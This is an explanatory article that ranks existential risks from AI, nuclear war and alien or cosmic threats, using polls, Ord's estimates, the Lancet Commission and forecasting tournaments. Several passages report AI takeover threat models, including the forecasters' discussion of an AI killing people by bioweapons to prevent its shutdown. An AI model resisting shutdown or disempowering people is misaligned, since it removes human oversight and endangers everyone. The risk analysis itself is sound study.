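# Ranking existential risks: artificial intelligence, human conflict and extraterrestrial threats

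## What is ranked, and by what measures

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many of the philosophers, astronomers and computer scientists who study such risks also compare them, asking whether humanity is more likely to end through artificial intelligence (AI), war among humans or something from beyond Earth. Money and political attention are limited, so anyone who wants to protect humanity has to decide where to begin. In *Existential Risks*, a founding text of the field, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed eleven kinds of sudden extinction, roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. Nuclear holocaust came second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and an asteroid or comet impact tenth. He put hostile aliens in a separate group of slow disasters in the far future, and he offered the whole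 order as a basis for discussion.

Pollsters put similar questions to the public. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) asked 1,101 US adults to choose up to three most likely causes of human extinction: 51% chose nuclear war, 25% a meteor or asteroid, 12% robots or AI, and 2% an alien invasion. A year later, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults, just after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These results are closer than they look, because YouGov asked people to compare threats while Public First asked about AI alone. A person can think AI is a serious danger and still name three worse ones. In a 2023 YouGov poll, nearly half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human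 race, but at least four other possible causes worried even more of them.

### Existential risk, extinction risk and global catastrophe

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people a risk threatens) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning the outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risk covers only outcomes in which no humans survive.

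A global catastrophe is severe harm on a worldwide scale from which humanity may still recover. There is no agreed threshold for how severe the harm must be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a literature review, mentions one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of everyone alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

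Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found extinction hard to define well and too narrow for the purpose, though it looks like the simplest of the three concepts. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the disaster. Nor would it matter in itself if humans evolved into another species or moved to other planets. With these changes, the definition becomes "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", but it still leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. Her examples include an all-out nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a permanent worldwide tyranny.

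Greaves therefore considered definitions based on how much of the future's value an event destroys. If the definition uses the value actually lost, nobody can be sure at the time whether an existential catastrophe has happened, because a tyranny that looks permanent may fall after thirty years. Definitions based on lost expected value or lost potential avoid that problem, but they make whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depend on someone's probability estimates.

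These choices can change how the threats rank. Xia and colleagues, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, estimate that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion of the roughly 8 billion people alive, and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion. That puts nuclear war near the top of a list of global catastrophes, but it ranks much lower on a list of extinction risks because ÓhÉigeartaigh judges it unlikely to cause extinction directly. Its place among existential risks depends on whether the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom was unsure they could, because earlier generations have already used up much of the easily reached fuel and ore, though surviving records of how things work would help.

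Greaves allows that a successor to humanity, even an artificial one, need not be a catastrophe if it has what made humans valuable or goes on to create beings that do. On that view, AI could cause human extinction without causing an existential catastrophe. Many people would reject the idea outright, and part of the disagreement is over the word "humanity", which Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, calls a more slippery concept than it first seems.

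Ranking by existential risk at all is also open to objection. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's threshold for existential risk as needlessly high because it puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category. Bostrom had written that an endurable risk may still be horrible and unacceptable, which answers the charge of callousness. But a list of existential risks still leaves such events off, so a reader who cares most about the next billion deaths needs a different list.

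### The three classes of threat

The AI class contains both misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept, and the misuse of AI by people. Bostrom illustrated misalignment with a superintelligent machine that, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes to global catastrophe: AI makes warfare more destructive or escalation more likely, it speeds up dangerous sciences such as biotechnology faster than governments can respond, or humans lose control of a system that plans better than they do. The third route has the most direct link to extinction. The other two are harder to classify, as Benthall (2026) points out in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, because if an AI system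 helps someone design a virus, or sets off nuclear weapons, the direct hazard is the virus or the weapons. Whoever compiles a ranking has to decide which class to count those deaths in, and must avoid counting them twice.

Human conflict means war among humans, above all nuclear war, which a government could start deliberately, by mistake after a false alarm, or by escalating a smaller fight. The number of warheads has fallen from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023, most of them Russian or American. More of the global danger comes from nuclear winter than from blast and radiation. Smoke from burning cities and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sunlight for years, and harvests would fail far from any battlefield. Estimates of billions of deaths depend on this effect. Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise and how far it would spread.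 ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts the higher estimates with the work of Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and milder effects.

Threats from space are either natural or alien. A natural cosmic threat has no intelligence behind it. An asteroid about ten kilometres across is the leading explanation for the mass extinction of 66 million years ago, and a nearby supernova (an exploding star) or gamma-ray burst (a brief, intense beam of radiation) could strip away much of the ozone layer. ÓhÉigeartaigh estimates that one such stellar event occurs in Earth's vicinity every 250 to 500 million years. An alien threat is harm from an extraterrestrial civilisation, its machines or its signals. There is no known case of such harm, and no physical record comparable to impact craters from which to estimate its frequency. Bostrom thought an encounter any time soon was very improbable, and was content to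 leave the matter to future generations because nothing could be done about it now.

### Scale, probability, timing and distance

Scale is the harm a threat would do if it came about. Benthall breaks risk into three factors: the probability of a hazard, the value of whatever is exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed. Scale is the product of the last two. Humans are widely exposed to a nuclear winter, for instance, but their vulnerability to extinction is much lower because they live in many environments and can adapt in many ways. A larger dispute is over what to count. If only deaths count, the extinction of 8 billion people is 1.6 times as bad as a war that kills 5 billion. Also counting the people who would otherwise have lived later makes extinction thousands or millions of times worse than the war. Greaves notes that this depends on contested theories of population ethics,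 some of which leave it unclear how bad extinction would be.

Probability here means the best estimate available on present knowledge. Some builders of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be certain at the time. In 2002 he gave a rate of one impact by an asteroid a kilometre or more across every half a million years, which is 1 in 5,000 per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. The estimate fell because astronomers had worked out the paths of 95% of these asteroids. The remaining 5% carry about a twentieth of the old risk, or 1 in 100,000, which is close to the newer figure.

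Timing covers when a threat could first strike and how long it would last. Nuclear war could begin today, whereas a superintelligent system can't do harm until someone builds it. The slow brightening of the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable to animals within several billion years. It is as certain as anything on the list and would kill whatever still lives here, but no one ranks it high because it is so far off.

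Distance is how far away the source is, in kilometres for a missile base and in light years for a star (a light year is the distance light travels in a year). It adds nothing to a ranking that already covers timing, warning and scale. Distance affects timing because nothing travels faster than light, so harm from a source fifty light years away takes at least fifty years to arrive. Distance can also allow more warning. Bostrom thought humanity would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid with a nuclear-armed rocket if astronomers saw it early enough. But a long journey gives no warning when the harm itself moves at the speed of light, as the radiation of a gamma-ray burst does, because it arrives at the moment it is first seen. For exploding stars, distance also weakens the dose, which counts under scale.

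### Combining the measures

The usual way to combine scale and probability is expected harm:

expected harm = probability × harm if it happens

A 1% chance of a disaster that kills 8 billion people has an expected death toll of 80 million. A 50% chance of one that kills 100 million has an expected death toll of 50 million, so the first ranks higher even though it will almost certainly not happen. Because the ranking depends on estimates, a small error in a tiny probability can change it when the harm is enormous.

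Probabilities also need a common period. Scientists often give a hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is r, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − r) multiplied by itself T times. The probability of at least one catastrophe in T years is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − r)^T

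A rate of 1% a year gives a probability of 63% over a century. Multiplying the rate by 100 would wrongly give 100%, but for small rates the two methods agree closely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the rate of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 per century. A probability per century can also be converted to an annual rate. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century corresponds to about 1 in 550 a year. Both conversions assume that the annual rate stays constant. This is a reasonable simplification for asteroids, but a poor one for a danger that humanity meets mainly once, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI.

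Many published figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given another. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate of a large nuclear war is 0.5% a year, which gives a 39% chance of war over a century, and that the conditional probability of extinction given such a war is 1%. The unconditional probability of extinction through nuclear war is then 39% × 1%, or about 0.4%. If a further 5% of such wars ended in a collapse without recovery, the existential risk would be 39% × 6%, or about 2.3%. These figures all describe the same scenario, and a careless comparison could use any of them. The most common mistake is to compare the risk from AI, given that someone has already built a superintelligent system, with the unconditional risk from nuclear war.

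The three threats in the table below and all their numbers are invented. Threat A ranks first by probability and by timing, threat C by scale, and threat B by expected deaths over a century. Only A can happen in the next fifteen years, and only C belongs on a list of extinction risks. If an extinction is counted as losing a trillion future lives, the expected loss from C is a billion lives, which moves C from last place to first by expected loss.

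| Invented threat | Deaths if it happens | Probability over 100 years | Earliest date | Distance of source | Expected deaths over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | 63% (1% a year) | now | on Earth | about 127 million |
| B | 4 billion | 10% | in 20 years | on Earth | 400 million |
| C | 8 billion (everyone) | 0.1% | in 60 years | 60 light years | 8 million |

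## Rankings that score each threat by likelihood and harm

Few published rankings cover AI, war and aliens together. One began in the popular book *Megacatastrophes!* (2012), in which the astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch and the science writer David Darling scored disasters from 0 (no problem) to 10 (total extinction). They gave a pandemic 7.5, an alien invasion 6, AI 5 and an asteroid impact 4. The book didn't score nuclear war, but in Big Think's *How will the world end, naturally or by our own hands?* (2023), Schulze-Makuch gave all-out nuclear war an 8 and called it the highest existential risk. He also thought the book's score of 2 for climate change was too low, because he and Darling had mostly been thinking of a new ice age. He kept asteroids at 4 and proposed no new scores for AI or aliens.

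### How the 0 to 10 scale works

Most of the scores come with two labels, one for probability and one for harm.

| Threat | Probability | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar superflare, nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst | low | total extinction | 3 |
| Asteroid impact | moderate | 10 million deaths or more | 4 |
| AI | moderate | 1 billion deaths or more | 5 |
| Alien invasion | moderate | total extinction | 6 |
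| Pandemic | high | 1 billion deaths or more | 7.5 |
| Nuclear war (added in 2023) | high | 1 billion deaths or more | 8 |

Comparing the rows shows roughly how much each label affects the score, and probability matters much more than the number of deaths. Among threats of moderate probability, going from 10 million deaths to 1 billion adds one point, and going from 1 billion to everyone adds another. Among threats that would kill everyone, going from low to moderate probability adds three points, and among those that would kill a billion, going from moderate to high adds two and a half or three. Nuclear war and a pandemic have the same two labels but differ by half a point, so the labels don't fully determine the score.

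Aliens rank above AI in the article because both are rated moderately probable, but an alien invasion is expected to kill everyone. The article doesn't give a number for "moderate" or the period it covers. Schulze-Makuch argues for taking aliens seriously because humans could do little to stop them, since any species able to travel between the stars would have far more advanced technology. That is a good reason to expect terrible harm if aliens invade, but it doesn't make an invasion more or less likely.

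His alien class also includes microbes that might reach Earth on returning space probes. This wouldn't require an interstellar journey, so it is easier to imagine happening soon, but there is no particular reason to expect it to kill everyone. If the "moderate" rating comes from the microbes and the "total extinction" rating from the invaders, the score of 6 doesn't describe either threat.

A rough calculation shows how likely an alien invasion would have to be to deserve its place. Suppose an AI disaster would kill 1 billion people and an invasion would kill all 8 billion. The invasion has the higher expected death toll if it is more than an eighth as likely as the AI disaster. If the AI disaster has a 1 in 10 chance this century, the invasion needs a chance of more than 1 in 80. Nobody has evidence for a chance that high, because astronomers have not found any alien civilisations. "Low"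 seems the better label for the likelihood of an invasion, and would give aliens the same pair of labels as a supernova and a score of 3, below AI and asteroids.

The AI score depends just as much on its harm label. Darling and Schulze-Makuch were mainly worried about a *Terminator*-style rogue machine, or about people so addicted to virtual reality that they could no longer function outside it. Someone who thinks misaligned AI could kill everyone would change "1 billion deaths or more" to "total extinction", which would raise the score to 6.

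The "high" rating for nuclear war is better supported. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, which models how long civilisations survive under nuclear threat, estimates a hazard rate of roughly 0.1% to 1% a year for those that keep their weapons on high alert. Over a century, that comes to between 10% and 63%, and "high" is a fair description of the upper half of that range. The model uses Earth's documented close calls as its example. The rate appears to have fallen since the Cold War, though too few years have passed to say by how much.

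But Schulze-Makuch also wrote that a nuclear war might not end humanity, though it would probably kill billions of people. That makes his top-ranked threat a global catastrophe, and his scale doesn't rate whether the survivors would recover.

### Ord's probabilities

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the probability that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. A war whose survivors eventually rebuilt would not count. Because every estimate in his table is for the same kind of outcome, he could rank the threats by probability alone.

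| Threat | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All existential risks, including some not shown here | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more of the total than everything else combined. Alien threats have no row.

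Ord could draw on physical evidence for the natural threats, such as impact records and how long humans and other species have survived. There is no comparable record for AI or engineered pandemics, so those numbers are his own judgements after reviewing the arguments. For AI, he began from what he took to be the general view among experts, that there was about a 1 in 2 chance of someone building systems that outperform humans at almost every task within the century. To get from there to 1 in 10, the chance that such systems bring about an existential catastrophe, given that they exist, has to be 1 in 5:

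1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

The 1 in 5 is easier to dispute than the 1 in 2. Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligent AI will arrive, but otherwise agrees with Ord, would put the overall risk at about 1 in 5. A person who accepts the 1 in 2 but thinks engineers will probably solve the control problem could put it at 1 in 100. Ord's figures also allow for people noticing the dangers and responding to them.

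Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. That puts AI somewhere between 1 in 30 and 3 in 10, and nuclear war between 1 in 3,000 and 3 in 1,000. For the two risks to be equal, he would have to have overestimated AI and underestimated nuclear war by a factor of ten each. The range for engineered pandemics runs from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 and overlaps with the range for AI, so his ranking of AI above pandemics is much less secure.

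Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000, is far below the survival model's range of 10% to 63% per century. Part of the gap may come from different views of how likely a war is, but both could be right if survivors almost always recover. If the chance of a war that brings down a technological civilisation is 10%, Ord's estimate implies that about one such collapse in a hundred is permanent. If the chance is 63%, it implies about one in six hundred. Anyone who shares Bostrom's doubts about rebuilding should give a much higher number than Ord did. If one collapse in five were permanent, even a 10% chance of collapse would mean a 2% existential risk from nuclear war, twenty times Ord's estimate.

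Ord revisited his estimates in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the worst emissions scenarios had become less likely, and the risk from nuclear war had risen, with a war in Ukraine and arms control in decline. He thought the race between AI companies had added to the risk from AI. Other changes had reduced it, because the leading systems had learned from human writing and so had a better grasp of human values than the game-playing agents he had worried about in 2020. He didn't publish a new table, so people still quote the 2020 numbers. Those numbers predate nearly all of today's AI systems and are best read as one careful person's judgment at the time.

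### The Lancet Commission's pyramid

The medical journal *The Lancet* set up a commission in December 2022 to compare threats to health over the rest of the century. Its co-chair Christopher Murray directs IHME, the health statistics institute at the University of Washington. IHME (2022) announced that the commission would look at pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity, drug-resistant infections and any other threats that emerged. AI was not on the list, but when the 35 commissioners presented their findings in Berlin in October 2026, they put the malicious use of AI in the highest category, together with nuclear conflict.

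They began with a broad idea of what a threat is. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, it covers the largest causes of future health loss that policy can do something about, including diseases, risk factors and social conditions. The unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the commissioners estimated how many of these years the world would lose between 2025 and 2100 in a plausible worst scenario and in a plausible best one, and took the difference:

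amenable loss = healthy years lost in the worst scenario − healthy years lost in the best scenario

UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the worst climate scenario, 4.4°C of warming, would lead to the loss of 1.89 billion more healthy years of life than the best, about 1.8°C. A collapse in international health aid could lead to the loss of up to 1.5 billion healthy years, nearly 70% of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

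This procedure reduced hundreds of candidates to 17. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* quotes the report's description of a pyramid with four levels. The top level holds the two threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100, nuclear conflict and malicious AI. The second holds 15 major catastrophic threats, each forecast to cause the loss of more than a billion healthy years, including conventional war, natural pandemics, air pollution, smoking and low educational attainment. The bottom two hold the lesser risks. Murray said that he and his colleagues had initially believed the three major threats were conflict, climate change and pandemics.

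#### Why nuclear conflict and AI came top

The commissioners ranked nuclear conflict and AI at the top because of the harm they could do in the worst case. Their expected harm alone would not have set them apart from other threats. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* puts the expected harm from malicious AI at about 10.4 billion healthy years lost, roughly the same as for obesity or natural pandemics.

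These totals can't pick out the threats that might end humanity. Suppose extinction would take an average of 40 healthy years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion in all. A 3% chance of extinction in the worst scenario, and none in the best, would then produce a loss of about 10 billion healthy years. So would a one in three chance of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, even though it involves no risk of extinction. Counting only to 2100 also leaves out nearly everyone who would have lived later. The commissioners' separate top level partly makes up for these problems, but it includes any threat with the potential for extinction, however unlikely.

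The *Lancet* editorial published with the report called the likelihood of both dangers low. For nuclear conflict, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commissioners' count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one close call every three years. These incidents are evidence about how easily a war could start. Whether a war could kill everyone depends on the famine that would follow, which the commissioners expect to reach every region of the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh judged extinction unlikely even with such a famine, so the case that nuclear war could cause extinction is weaker than the headlines suggest.

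The evidence on AI is thinner. The report acknowledges that no malicious AI event of global magnitude has happened yet, and the commission's forecasters gave widely different estimates. CNN contrasts this with obesity, for which researchers can measure trends in every country. The figures for AI and obesity are both around 10 billion healthy years, but the AI figure is largely theoretical rather than extrapolated from data.

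#### What the AI category includes

The commissioners' term "malicious use" covers misaligned AI as well as people misusing AI. Common Dreams quotes the report on a "final pathway" in which humans lose control of unaligned artificial general intelligence, which develops subgoals that lead it to disempower or eliminate people. The danger would be greatest if such systems gained access to financial networks, infrastructure or physical tools. The other pathways include bioweapons, autonomous nuclear weapons and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks.

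This makes the commission's AI category broader than Ord's. The commission counts a pandemic engineered with AI as malicious AI, and limits its separate pandemic category to natural outbreaks without AI involvement. Ord would probably have put the same event under engineered pandemics. Their apparent agreement that AI is a top threat therefore comes partly from how each sorted biological weapons. The commission's AI and war categories also overlap, which is the double counting that Benthall warned about. The commissioners list AI deployment of nuclear weapons among the ways a nuclear conflict could begin, and autonomous nuclear weapons among the ways to misuse AI.

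#### What the commission left out

To be included, a threat had to offer opportunities for intervention. This rule excludes anything that would be equally bad whatever governments did. If a gamma-ray burst hit Earth without warning, everyone might die, but the losses would be the same in the best and worst scenarios.

Asteroids are different because astronomers can look for them and engineers are learning to deflect them. CSIS's interview summary, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, quotes Murray as saying "We excluded meteors". Their expected harm would have been too small for the list anyway. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the chance of a large impact this century as 1 in 120,000. Even if such an impact killed everyone, the expected loss would be 320 billion ÷ 120,000, or about 2.7 million healthy years, far below the threshold of a billion. The commission also left out mirror life, a proposed kind of synthetic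 organism built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, because it was too early to include.

None of the 17 threats involves aliens. The method would be hard to apply to them, because a forecaster would need a plausible worst scenario, a plausible best scenario and a policy that could move the world from one to the other. The list also omits gamma-ray bursts, and neither omission is evidence that the threat is harmless.

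The rule suits the commission's purpose of helping governments decide what to do. The editorial says the goal was not to rank threats, and Ibrahim Abubakar, one of the commissioners, described the results as a guide to how much change policymakers could achieve. A health minister has good reason to care more about smoking, which policy can reduce, than about supernovas. But because amenable loss measures how much policy could help, a large danger that nobody can reduce will score lower than a small, preventable one. The commission plans to update its assessment every year, so AI's place in it could change quickly.

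### Where the three orders agree

The astrophysicist Avi Loeb often writes about alien technology, and the titles in *Opinion Essays by Avi Loeb* include "Benefits of Extraterrestrial Intelligence Over AI", "Political Violence Makes No Sense" and "Should We Worry About Interstellar Predators?" None of the titles from mid-2025 to April 2026 mentions a ranking of AI, human conflict and aliens. His Loeb Scale classifies interstellar objects, so it doesn't compare aliens with other dangers.

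The other three rankings look like this side by side:

| | 0 to 10 scale (2012 and 2023) | Ord (2020) | Lancet Commission (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the order | labels for probability and deaths | chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years | potential for extinction, then healthy years lost by 2100 |
| Nuclear war | 8 | 1 in 1,000 | top level |
| AI | 5 | 1 in 10 | top level |
| Asteroid impact | 4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | excluded |
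| Alien threat | 6 | no row | not on the list |

All three rankings put AI and nuclear war ahead of asteroids, even though they use different rules. The evidence about asteroids is also the strongest, so this part of the order is fairly reliable. Aliens outrank AI only on the 0 to 10 scale, where their position depends on a probability label that Schulze-Makuch didn't justify.

Whether AI or nuclear war ranks first depends on what the author counts. Nuclear war can rank first even if one accepts Ord's probability for AI. If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, a 1 in 10 chance of it would mean an expected 800 million deaths. A war between Russia and the United States that killed 5 billion would match that if it had a 16% chance of happening within the century, or about 0.17% a year. That rate is near the low end of the range in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*. People who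 agree on the facts could therefore reasonably start with nuclear war if they want to prevent the most deaths this century, or with AI if they want to protect the long-term future.

Scores like these are useful for showing what a ranking depends on, because a reader can change one label or number and see how the order changes. They are much less useful as evidence of how large the risks are. Schulze-Makuch's "moderate" and Ord's 1 in 5 are each the judgement of one or two people, and putting a judgement on a numerical scale adds no information. Asking many experts the same question at least shows how much their judgements differ.

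## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Since 2008, researchers have several times asked groups of people how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100, and from what cause. These groups rated AI a more likely cause than nuclear war, but their median estimates for AI range from less than 0.4% to 5%. The researchers did not ask about an alien attack, so the groups gave no estimate for it.

### Building a group estimate

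A group estimate depends heavily on who answers. Specialists know their field best, but some chose it because they were already worried. Researchers therefore often add superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), superforecasters have stayed accurate over several years, and some qualified on Good Judgment Open, a continuous online tournament about geopolitics. But their record mostly covers questions that resolved within two years, so a forecast for 2100 is far outside it.

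The wording of a question and the format of the answer can also change people's estimates. In the largest tournament so far, "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, which is easier to reach than zero. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds (1 in 1,000) instead of percentages (0.1%). A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible.

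Every question also needs an end date. Researchers usually summarize the answers with the median, or middle answer, because a few extreme answers barely change it. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published risk estimates, gives an example from the forecasting website Metaculus. In July 2019 its users gave a median probability of 1% for human extinction by 2100, but a mean of 8%. Most of them thought extinction very unlikely, but a minority with high estimates raised the mean. The median alone doesn't show that minority, or how many people gave extremely low estimates. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* shows that 3 to 6% of the forecasts on each extinction question in the 2022 tournament were exactly zero.

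### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal survey. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported their median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 as 5% from superintelligent AI, 4% from all wars combined and 1% from nuclear wars alone. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%.

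By the median estimates, AI was therefore five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but only slightly more likely than war in general. War was rated far more likely to kill at least a billion people, at 30% against 5% for AI. The estimate for extinction from AI was also 5%, so the typical participant seems to have expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone. The medians for war imply that about one in eight wars on that scale would cause extinction.

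Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) tied with AI at 5%. Fourteen years later, the organisers of the largest tournament on existential risk did not ask about extinction caused by these weapons. People's worries at the time partly determine which risks are listed.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They had left out blank answers, although some people may have left a box blank because they thought the risk was zero. They also suspected unpacking bias, the tendency to judge something more probable after seeing it broken down into parts. And people who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably take such risks more seriously than most.

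### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more elaborate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in fields related to existential risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction so that the two groups would converge on good estimates.

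Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons, and revised their forecasts and reasons. Good written arguments won prizes. The organisers could not wait for the outcomes of questions about dates after 2030, so they used reciprocal scoring for these. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the closest predictions scored highest.

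These were the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Non-anthropogenic (not caused by humans) | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – |
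| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. These figures are rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters ranked the two risks the other way around, with nuclear war at 0.001% and AI at 0.0001%.

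The organisers also asked how participants would spend money and researchers' time. Both groups gave AI the largest share in nearly every version of the question, including how to divide an extra $10,000. The exception was that superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share when dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on catastrophic risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, even though they thought nuclear risk should get more money overall. A forecaster can therefore give AI the largest share of additional money without considering it the greater danger.

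### Where an alien attack would fit

The eight risks in the Oxford survey did not include aliens. Participants could add other risks, and they suggested asteroid and comet impacts and contamination carried back by space probes, but the published summary does not mention an alien attack. The overall figure of 19% covers extinction from any cause, so it would include an alien attack.

The extinction questions in the 2022 tournament covered AI, nuclear war, non-anthropogenic causes and all causes together. An alien attack would count under all causes and arguably under non-anthropogenic causes. But the examples that a commenter gave under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement were dangers such as asteroids, comets and volcanoes, and the forecasters may never have thought about aliens. If they did, the superforecasters' median of 0.0043% for non-anthropogenic causes, or about 1 in 23,000,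 would put a low upper limit on the risk from aliens. This is weak evidence, because the question was about something else.

Aird's database also contains a very different estimate, made by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong in 2015. They gave a figure of 0.5% for "uncertain risks", a mixed group of threats that seem very unlikely but that people may have badly underestimated. The group includes animals with artificially enhanced minds and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and the figure was meant to allow for how little anyone knows about such threats. It is 100 times the 0.005% they gave for nuclear war, but they did not say how much of it belonged to aliens, so the two figures don't show whether they considered aliens a greater threat than nuclear war.

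### Why the two groups differed most on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 differed by 2.6 points for AI and about half a point for nuclear war. But the ratios were almost the same, with the experts' estimate 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks, so much of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile humanity is in general.

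Recruitment may explain some of this. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, a movement in which existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who agreed to spend months on such an unusual project were more open than their colleagues to unusual ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone.

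Participants also disagreed about AI. According to Hadshar's summary of the team discussions, they argued about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill everyone if it did. Sceptics said that the logistics would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting them down. Those who were more worried listed bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible methods, and pointed out that an AI system might need to succeed only once. They added that it might have a motive, such as preventing humans from shutting it down, or might use up resources that people need to survive.

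The point about remote places is a good reason to doubt extinction, but not a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The experts' median for an AI catastrophe was 12%, or 5.6 times the superforecasters'. This ratio is somewhat smaller than the one for extinction, as one would expect if arguments about survivors had persuaded the sceptics.

In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. This helps separate the dispute about when AGI will arrive from the dispute about how dangerous it would be. AGI here meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation.

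| Median risk of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming the same arrival date for AGI closes only part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Extending the forecast by a century closes much more of it, so the two groups may have disagreed less about whether AGI could cause extinction than about how quickly it would. However, only 21 to 23 experts answered these questions, and their answers changed with the definition of AGI. When forecasters were asked to assume instead that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, the experts' median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' stayed at 1%.

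### Why debate changed few minds

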